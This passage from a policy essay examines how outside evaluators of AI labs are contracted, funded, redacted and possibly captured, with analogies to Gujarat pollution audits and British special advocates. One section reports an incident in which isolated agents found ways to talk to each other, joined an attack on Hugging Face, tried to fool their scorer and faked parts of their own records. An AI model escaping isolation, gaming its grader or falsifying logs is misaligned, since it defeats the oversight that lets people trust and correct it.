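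Employees who watch the evaluators might well prevent leaks. They would also hear every question, and a worried engineer might not mention the three weeks to the virologist with a colleague from management in the room. The second measure would do the public little harm if it only kept individuals from working at two companies, but if it bound whole organisations, it could make a future version of METR's four-company study impossible.

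*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their pledges. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

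Anthropic admitted in its reply that it could block reports by new firms, which confirms part of the story. Its account of established evaluators is hard to reconcile with the review of its misalignment chapter that Jurkovic and colleagues published a week later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a partnership evaluation of Claude from March 2023, so METR was hardly a new firm, but Anthropic still held a veto over the review. Anthropic did not use the veto, so perhaps it was describing what it does in practice. OpenAI's reply also differs from its 2025 contract excerpts, which require written approval. OpenAI may have changed its terms since then, or may not enforce the clause strictly.

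An evaluator's inexperience is a weak reason to give the AI company a right to approve the reports. A new evaluator could easily misread a test, and the company should have a chance to point that out, but a right to comment before publication would be enough. If the evaluator still refused to correct a mistake, the company could publish a rebuttal.

### The terms METR and Anthropic announced

METR set out its general terms on 14 October and applied them in its two November publications. Under these terms, the company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redactions and whether its findings depend on them.

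The right to disclose redactions offers protection even when the redacted information stays secret. If METR had employed the virologist, it could have warned readers that her view of the safeguards rested on evidence they couldn't see, even though it could not have told them about the shortened training.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish what evidence they can and their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

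Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six-member METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and it supplied the team's workspace and equipment. Supplying the equipment is a sensible precaution, since files on a company laptop are less likely to leave the company, but it could also let Anthropic see which files the evaluators open, unless the contract rules that out.

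These terms are clearly better than the ones they replaced:

| Arrangement | Could the company block the report? | What could it remove? | Could the evaluator disclose the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stricter excerpt, November 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Anything, as a condition of approval | The excerpt grants no such right |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw in silence beforehand | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, and METR did so for cuts it thought highly relevant |
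| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | They reported that there were none |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Not its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| New firms at Anthropic, in Stan's account | Yes, by refusing to sign off | Not reported | Not reported |

The improvement is mostly in the second and fourth columns. Companies have given up some of their power to block a report or hide that they changed it, but they have kept almost all their power to remove facts.

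Anthropic can also still decide whether to continue the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. That criticism came out a month before the new terms, which may have made access somewhat more secure. Expelling METR soon after inviting it in so publicly would damage Anthropic's reputation. Letting a contract with a little-known firm expire would probably do less damage.

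### The companies' case for control

The companies have good reasons to worry about evaluators leaking what they learn. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to the people who made them. A rival would pay a lot for the same access. If an evaluator later passes a training method to a rival, even by accident, a court can award damages but can't make the method secret again. Both companies were also seeking enormous valuations from investors, who would presumably care about such a leak.

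The other worry is that a report may help attackers by describing a weakness that the company has not yet repaired. Anthropic cited both concerns on 15 October, saying that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Evaluators can also be easier to steal from than the companies they examine. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in an August update. In March, attackers stole a credential that let software use public AI models, and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

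METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they discuss it under a codename. This makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake.

Another argument for secrecy is that it gives evaluators more access. A company that fears publication will show evaluators less, so the public may learn more from a redacted report by someone who saw everything than from a complete report by someone who saw little. The acceleration assessment offers some support for this, because METR saw a great deal and could publish only part of it. But METR's pilot suggests that evaluators can gain access without giving up editorial independence. METR found that the four companies gave it more of both than in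 earlier work, including more access to non-public information.

Most of these dangers also have little to do with what an evaluator publishes. A thief who breaks into METR gets the raw files whatever the report contains, and a disloyal evaluator can pass secrets to a rival without publishing anything. Control over the report helps only where its text would reveal hazardous information or a trade secret. Against the other dangers, a company needs better control over who can access the material.

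### Securing the access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a task force on that problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, including people from leading AI developers, and had Google's support. They found that the lack of shared standards harms both sides: developers restrict access because they fear a breach, and evaluators then lack the information they need.

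They identify seven risks:

- Someone could steal the model.
- Someone could reconstruct its abilities elsewhere.
- Someone could tamper with it.
- Someone could learn to get round its safeguards.
- An evaluator could expose material by accident.
- An attacker could steal an evaluator's login details.
- Access could outlast the job it was meant for.

Hurel and colleagues then set these risks against six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. They give each combination a rough severity rating so that the precautions can match the danger. The precautions are technical measures, procedures or contract terms, and each is the responsibility of the developer, the evaluator or both. They follow familiar security principles. *Least privilege* means giving people only the access their task requires,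 and *assume breach* means planning as though an intruder were already inside. Access also ends on a fixed date.

For the virologist, this could mean a login that opens only the biology tests and expires on her last day. That would protect the company well and leave her free to write what she likes about the tests. But she might not have been able to write the second and third sentences of her finding, because she learned about the shortened training by talking to staff and looking around. Least privilege suits an evaluator who already knows what to ask for, but an embedded evaluator is useful partly because she can come across a test that nobody told her about. The company could still limit her ability to copy files or change the model without limiting what she can read.

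### When the secret is the evidence

Better security would not resolve disputes over intellectual property. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

The overlap arises because evaluators and rivals want to know nearly the same things. Evaluators want to know what a model can do, how fast its successors are improving, how the company trained it and how much computing power went into making it safe. If a new training method doubles the pace of progress, that speed is commercially valuable and also means safeguards may soon be out of date. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment fit this pattern.

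Redaction can therefore make the public record too reassuring, even if every cut is justified. If the virologist's model had refused all 40 requests, the company could have published the refusals with little risk once it retired the questions. Because the model helped in 11 cases, those transcripts have to stay secret. Similarly, a company whose AI tools barely speed up its research has few valuable figures to hide. Evidence of safety is often easier to publish than evidence of danger, so someone who reads only the published evidence from many reviews will tend to underestimate the risk.

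A redaction statement helps readers correct for this if it gives the topic of the removed material. If an evaluator reports that the company removed the results of its virus tests, readers have reason to worry more. But the removal is weaker evidence of a problem if companies routinely remove such results, whether good or bad.

The overlap also has limits. The virologist could report that her requests succeeded 11 times in 40, what the pass mark was and how long staff had known, without teaching an attacker how to succeed. She could say that "a change in training" made the model less safe without describing the change. The company mainly needs to keep the explanation of the danger secret, and has much less need to hide that the danger exists. The hardest cases are findings that are themselves secret, such as a precise figure for how quickly a company's methods are improving. A rounded figure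 might sometimes be enough for the public and of little use to a rival.

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR complained that current norms force evaluators to justify beforehand "every scrap of information" they would like to share. That is a poor fit for a young science, where evaluators can't always tell in advance which seemingly trivial details may matter to researchers who haven't seen the files. A contract could instead let evaluators publish anything unless the company gives a specific reason for each cut. It could also let someone other than the company settle disputes over those reasons.

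A contract could also end the confidentiality of commercial secrets after a set time, since they lose value as rivals catch up. OpenAI's two-year limit, however, exempts trade secrets. An expiry date would eventually let other researchers check an evaluator's work, although the model would have been on sale for a long time by then.

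## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A contract may let an evaluator publish her findings, but that helps the public only if she is willing to find fault. A company that wants a favourable verdict may not need to censor its evaluator if it can choose a sympathetic one. The EU appoints its own scientific panel and governments employ their own testers, but private evaluators usually gain access to an AI company at the company's invitation. In autumn 2026, developers, evaluators and their critics argued publicly about who should choose and pay evaluators.

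### Anthropic hires a business partner

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026. Its staff attack the models to find weaknesses, check whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic probably had to choose between paying an evaluator itself and relying on the few that work for free. It deserves some credit for admitting that its arrangement is second best.

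The relationship goes beyond payment for the evaluation, though. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the consultancy's staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. So Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt the models that its evaluators test. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, that could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's, even if pooled funding paid for the evaluation.

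On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve organisations that test AI or study how to test it. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted funding that evaluators could be confident of keeping after an unflattering report.

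Accenture seems clearly to fail the first of these conditions. Anthropic controls the funding, so Accenture can rely only on Anthropic's goodwill if it reports something unwelcome. There is no sign, however, that Accenture's pay depends on what it finds.

A month later, Anthropic set out a looser test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it passes, because it takes in around $70 billion a year and would survive the loss of any single client, unlike a small firm that depends on one contract. But losing Anthropic would hurt the people who run the Claude business group much more than it would hurt Accenture as a whole. Investors evidently valued the deal, since Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in after-hours trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture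 To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

### METR refuses the money and takes the credits

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also declines gifts made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

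METR does accept free credits for the companies' models. This is a fairly mild conflict of interest when METR uses a company's credits to test that company's models, since it would otherwise have to pay the company for access. But METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering, and that work would become more expensive if a company withdrew them.

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate, which was the largest test of METR's independence that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofits' 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

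In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to talk to each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Some learned to fake parts of their own records to make it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators found successful fakes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

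OpenAI helped the investigators produce this detailed and unflattering account of a failure at the company. They had planned to spend two days in its offices. After they questioned how OpenAI had built the datasets, and later pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more transcripts. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits.

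OpenAI still decided who investigated and which dates they covered. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in to the company's own systems. The investigators also did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its internal inquiry or how it planned to prevent a repeat. Readers therefore learned more about how the agents behaved than about how well the company did, which a regulator investigating the same accident would presumably have examined first.

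METR refused OpenAI's money but still wanted its cooperation. As in its four-company pilot, METR admitted, this time in a footnote, that concern for its relations with developers had affected its drafting and its handling of redactions. Its staff were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

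### Marriages, former employers and shared offices

Three weeks after the report appeared, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a wave of criticism about METR's ties. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

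METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing means the investigator was not reviewing a company that their spouse helped to govern. It would be even more reassuring to know when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat, since people seldom join a board at a few days' notice.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but argues that METR understates the problem. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people whose books she was auditing. SE Gyges thinks that, by this standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic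 altogether.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looks beyond individuals to the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were nonprofits with similar connections to oil money. He also quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks a reasonable outsider might well trust it less.

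METR's ban on gifts from laboratory employees does not fully answer this. Several of its donations come through pooled funds or on the recommendation of a grant-making fund, so readers would have to trace the money back another step to learn whether the original donors own shares in AI companies. However, a donor with a stake in Anthropic has no obvious way to influence one sentence in one review. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that his argument is mostly about appearances and legitimacy, and he has not shown that any finding changed because of a donor.

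*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's written standard for independent evaluations. Its employment question is whether any evaluator *simultaneously* works for the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can honestly answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and the European Commission asks candidates for its scientific panel about the previous five years.

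He gives examples of people whose conflicts of interest did not exclude them. One is the member of METR's November team who discussed a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this, so the example counts more against the standard than against METR. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered it. In a third case, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the arrangement. That conflict would, if anything, give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly.

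### The small-field defence

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Their argument has some merit, because hardly anyone learns how a company trains its largest models except by working at one, and a reviewer who has never seen the process may not know where the problems usually are. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at Anthropic might leave nobody who could understand its records.

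But this defence only explains why evaluators are often former laboratory employees, not why someone needs to discuss a job with the company while reviewing it. A team of three can usually do without a member who is in such talks.

Other small fields let experts with conflicts of interest take part in a limited way. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let an expert with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have a company's former employees suggest where to look while someone else writes the conclusions. Much of the work also doesn't require experience at a leading laboratory. For example, a statistician checking METR's growth estimates mainly needs to know statistics.

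The field may not stay so small. Two billion dollars would pay for a lot of training, and how Anthropic and Accenture spend it will partly determine whether the next generation of evaluators learns the work inside or outside the laboratories.

### An industry body

The developers have also discussed setting up their own organisation to test models. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

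FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms, gets most of its money from the fees and fines they pay. That funding could give the firms influence over it, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel firms. An AI equivalent without legal backing would have the same kind of funding but lack FINRA's powers and government supervision, and a developer that disliked a result could leave.

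An industry body could still improve on the present arrangements. If developers paid a fixed levy and the body chose the evaluators, no company could reward a friendly reviewer or drop a harsh one. The companies would still have a common interest in tests that all of them can pass, so the membership of the body's board would matter a great deal.

A White House official told Curi that the companies first need to agree on what they want. Some officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too close to the top developers, but that concern doesn't support giving the job to the developers themselves. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and little reason to be lenient, but each laboratory would have to reveal its secrets to the competitors it most wants to keep them from.

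OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Companies under such a duty could still shop for a lenient evaluator unless somebody else made the choice. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that the company fix the problems they find. She said third-party assessment had repeatedly fallen short in finance and aviation.

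### Four kinds of capture

Critics of METR and Accenture often combine several complaints, but a remedy for one may not address the others. Suppose the virologist is reviewing a company's next model.

The company pays the reviewer and may hire her again next year. Thinking about that next contract while deciding how to word a borderline finding is enough for capture by *money*, even if she never takes a bribe or lies. A pooled fund would largely remove this problem, provided the company has no say in who is paid next. It would do little about a reviewer with other business at stake, such as Accenture.

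Future jobs are harder to regulate than fees because a reviewer may hope for one that nobody has offered. For example, an engineer might mention to a biologist over lunch that the company she is reviewing wants to hire someone in her field at four times her present salary. The usual remedy is a waiting period before a reviewer can join the company, with full disclosure of any job talks. Waiting periods make the work less attractive, which matters when evaluators are scarce. The prospect of a job may also influence reviewers less than it seems to, because a company might prefer to hire a reviewer who found something its own staff had missed.

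Even an evaluator who works for a charity and wants no job in industry can't study a company's next model unless the company lets her back in. METR described this fear of losing access in its footnote. Neither donations nor a pooled fund can relieve it, but a legal right of access would. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position in this respect than any private evaluator, because it can demand evidence whether or not a company liked its last decision.

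Finally, a reviewer may want nothing from the company and still agree with it, because she trained with its staff, reads the same papers and shares their sense of which risks are serious. *Shared outlook* is the hardest kind to detect, partly because people who have it regard it as ordinary good judgement. Recusal doesn't help if all the available replacements share it. The signatories of the Forum's letter proposed a better approach, in which each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish where they disagree.

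A shared outlook could also bias METR in either direction. Bak-Coleman worries that its connections make it too comfortable with the industry. Critics of effective altruism may well fear the opposite, that evaluators from a movement preoccupied with catastrophe will overstate the danger. Both may be partly right, since an evaluator who worries mainly about rogue AI might examine that risk severely and barely look at fraud or discrimination.

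### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

Most evidence about capture is hard to interpret. If firms that choose their own auditors get better reports, the auditors may be biased, or the firms may be better run. The most useful study avoids this problem with a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

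The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a different system for two years and left the rest under the existing one.

The new system changed several things at once:

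1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the plant could not withhold it.
3. Independent engineers visited a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also had engineers measure emissions at plants under the old system. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose figures that would let the plants pass.

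Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant's emissions were within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, made the difference.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The reductions came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

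### How far the result travels

The finding about people who worked under both systems is probably the most applicable to AI evaluation. The experiment gives a reason to ask about the payment terms in the Accenture arrangement even if nobody doubts that its staff are professionals with reputations to protect. Gujarat's auditors were also professionals, and the regulator could disqualify them.

The scale of the dishonesty is much less likely to carry over. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic for a year, which is hardly how a Gujarat auditor behaved, and nothing comparable to a gap between 7 and 59 per cent has come to light in AI. Several features of the experiment would also be difficult to copy:

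- *The engineers could check the answer.* Particulates have a concentration, and a second person with the same equipment should get about the same number. Two honest biologists may disagree about whether a model gave "usable help" with a virus. Someone could still repeat the tests and catch an evaluator who had invented results, but not one who had interpreted them generously.
- *There were hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors.* Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and evaluators specialise. If just two organisations can test a model for biological risks, drawing one of them at random doesn't achieve much.
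- *The plants had to accept an auditor, and the regulator could punish them.* An AI company that dislikes its randomly assigned evaluator can currently refuse to open the door.
- *Pollution readings were not worth stealing.* Rotating evaluators at random would let more people see each company's secrets, which is what the companies say they fear.

The experiment also can't show which of the changes were responsible for the results, because the same plants got all of them. Pooled funding, the change AI companies talk about most, might accomplish little without random assignment and re-checks. The experiment addressed financial incentives directly, but not every kind of capture. If evaluators share an outlook, choosing among them at random would still select someone with that outlook.

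The lesson therefore applies more strongly to Accenture than to METR. Anthropic could apply parts of it without waiting for a law. For example, it could put five years of fees into a fund it doesn't control, and let another organisation choose a tenth of Faculty's tests at random and repeat them. A standards body could go further and assign evaluators to all its members.

### How much a pass is worth

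Readers of a safety announcement usually learn only that an outside reviewer was satisfied. How much that should reassure them depends on how the company obtained the verdict. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 new models (10 per cent) have a serious flaw. An honest but fallible reviewer passes 20 per cent of the flawed models and 95 per cent of the sound ones, so 200 flawed models and 8,550 sound ones pass. Of the 8,750 models that pass, 2.3 per cent are flawed, so a model she approves is less than a quarter as likely to have a serious flaw as one that hasn't been reviewed.

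Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the reviewer is captured and would pass every model. On average, 440 flawed models now pass. The chance that a passed model is flawed roughly doubles, to 4.8 per cent, even though the reviewer is probably honest.

In the last case every reviewer is honest, but the company can privately approach five of them and publish only a favourable review. A flawed model has an 80 per cent chance of failing each review. The probability that it fails all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so about 67 per cent of flawed models get at least one pass, as do nearly all sound models.

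| How the company got its pass | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest reviewer | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
| One reviewer, with a 30% chance of capture | 44% | 96.5% | 4.8% |
| Best of five honest reviewers | 67% | Almost 100% | About 7% |
| A reviewer who passes everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |

With these numbers, choosing among honest reviewers does more damage than a substantial risk of a dishonest one. Conflict-of-interest rules would not catch this, because none of the five reviewers has done anything wrong. Announcing each review publicly before it starts would expose the practice. If readers learned that four reviewers had failed the model and one had passed it, they could be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the model was flawed.

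The same calculation shows the value of several reviewers when the company can't hide any of the results. If all five passed the model and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a serious flaw would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if they share an outlook and would all miss the same flaws, the extra opinions add nothing and the risk stays at 2.3 per cent.

When the honest reviewer fails a model, the chance that it is flawed rises from 10 to 64 per cent. A 30 per cent chance that the reviewer is captured does not change that figure, because a captured reviewer never fails a model, so any fail must come from an honest one. This is why METR's correction of Anthropic's "factor of 2" wording can persuade even a reader who suspects METR of being too friendly with the company. A reader who suspects METR of alarmism should take its reassurances more seriously than its warnings.

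Real readers don't know any of these figures, and nobody has measured a 30 per cent chance of capture at Accenture or anywhere else. Some could be estimated if companies published how many evaluators they approached and evaluators published how many models they have failed. If an evaluator has reviewed thirty models and never objected to one, her next approval should reassure people much less than her first.

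## Lawyers cleared to see secret evidence

The AI reviewers described so far all do roughly the same job, which is to read confidential evidence and decide whether they agree with the company or government that showed it to them. A *special advocate* in the British courts does nearly the opposite. She is a security-cleared barrister who reads the government's secret evidence against someone and argues that person's side, whatever she privately thinks of it. Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in immigration cases that involved national security. The system is probably the most developed attempt anywhere to have a substitute challenge secret reasons for someone who can't see them.

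### Inside a closed case

Suppose an informant tells the security service that a man handed £5,000 to a known plotter in a Leeds café on 3 March. Between 2005 and 2011, the Home Secretary needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to impose a *control order*, which might include a curfew, an electronic tag and a ban on most visitors. But telling the man about the alleged payment could expose the informant.

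Under a *closed material procedure*, the court therefore hears the case in two parts. The man and his own lawyers attend the open part, but only the special advocate represents his interests in the closed part. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints her. She is not the man's lawyer and does not answer to him.

The House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) sets out the rules for control orders. The advocate may talk to the man freely until the government gives her the secret material. After that, she needs the court's permission to talk to him. He can still write to her, but she may only acknowledge his letters. She can question the officer who handled the informant and search the files for contradictions. But she can't ask the man where he was on 3 March, so she will miss his alibi unless he happens to mention it.

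The advocate can also try to move evidence into the open part of the case. The minister must disclose everything relevant unless the judge agrees that disclosure would harm the public interest. The advocate might argue that it wouldn't, for example because a newspaper has already printed the same facts. The judge must consider ordering a gist, or summary, of the secret evidence. If the minister refuses to disclose what the judge thinks the man should have, the judge can bar the minister from relying on it, and the order may then fail.

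AI companies face no such threat when they redact a reviewer's report, since they can remove the evidence and still cite the conclusion. The threat seems to make authorities disclose more. Baroness Hale, one of the judges in an earlier round of AF's case, observed that elsewhere in the world, "if pushed, the authorities discover that more can be disclosed" than they first thought.

### What the person must be told

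The courts did not settle until 2009 whether an advocate can protect someone who doesn't know what he is accused of. AF, a man under a control order, had argued before a High Court judge, Sir Duncan Ouseley, that his hearing was unfair. The judge accepted that the essence of the case against AF was secret and that AF did not know what it was, but thought the special advocates had protected him sufficiently. He quashed the order on a different ground, and both sides appealed. In 2007, five judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed with one another about whether the hearing was fair. Lord Bingham thought it had been unfair, Lord Hoffmann thought that a special advocate was enough in principle, and the other three thought it depended on the case. When the case went back to the High Court, AF's special advocates joined his lawyers in arguing that the hearing they had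 taken part in was unfair.

In February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court held that a special advocate could help make up for secrecy by testing the evidence, but could not do this usefully unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

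The court applied this test to each man separately. One knew that the government accused him of raising money for terrorists through fraud. He had seen evidence of the fraud, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so he couldn't effectively challenge that link. The court found that Britain had violated his right to have a court review his detention. Another man had received names, dates, places and surveillance photographs, and the court found no violation. This gave him a chance to answer the allegations, but he boycotted his hearing in protest, and his special advocates asked no questions in the closed session because they decided that this would serve him best.

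In June 2009, nine judges of the House of Lords unanimously applied the Strasbourg ruling to control orders. Law Gazette's *Closed material* explains that a hearing can be fair even if the person never learns the sources or details of the evidence, as long as he can give effective instructions about the allegations. But Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, notes that the government may not base an order "solely or to a decisive degree" on material it won't disclose even in summary. In the Leeds example, "you gave money to a plotter in a café in early March" might well be enough, but "you finance terrorism" would not.

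The judges made no exception for overwhelming secret evidence. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that suspicion is a low threshold, so a judge may be convinced by facts that the suspect could innocently explain. He also thought the public needs to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

In response to the ruling, the Home Secretary revoked the orders against AF and another man, AE, rather than tell them more. In 2010, the High Court quashed both orders.

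The right to a gist protects only people at risk of consequences about as severe as a control order. In 2011 the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, heard the case of Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing the Home Office for discrimination. The court held, with one judge dissenting, that fairness did not always require a gist in a case like his, partly because his liberty was not at stake. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2018. A nurse who objects to an AI company's danger threshold would have an even weaker claim to a gist, because nobody has made a decision about her in particular.

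The UK Parliament left a similar gap when it extended closed procedures to ordinary civil claims in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights had wanted a duty to provide a gist of the secret evidence, as the committee's *Legislative Scrutiny* discusses. The Act requires the judge only to consider requiring a summary, although it preserves whatever rights a person has under human rights law.

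### Judging and opposing

The virologist in the earlier examples judges the company's evidence. If she thinks the company is probably right, she reports that she agrees, perhaps with reservations. A special advocate with the same opinion would spend her two weeks building the best case that the company is wrong, and leave the decision to someone else.

An advocate's duty to object offers some protection against reviewers coming to share the outlook of the people they review, because she can argue an objection well without believing it. It also gives her a reason to keep looking for problems after she has privately made up her mind. But her objections are weak evidence that anything is wrong, since she would have objected anyway. When METR criticises a company, readers learn something because METR could have approved instead. An advocate's argument is useful only if somebody with power over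 the decision, and no stake in it, has to weigh it. The public would therefore gain very little if an AI company hired an official opponent and ruled on her objections itself, though the company would gain a good critic.

The public also learns little from an advocate, because she speaks in a closed courtroom and outsiders learn only what the judge includes in the open judgment. The public learns far more from METR's redacted reports.

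It is also unclear whom an advocate in an AI case would represent. AF wanted his control order lifted, and his advocates could work towards that without asking him. The people exposed to an AI model's risks want different things, and some want to use the model. An advocate could collect their objections before reading the secret file, but she would still have to choose which ones to press.

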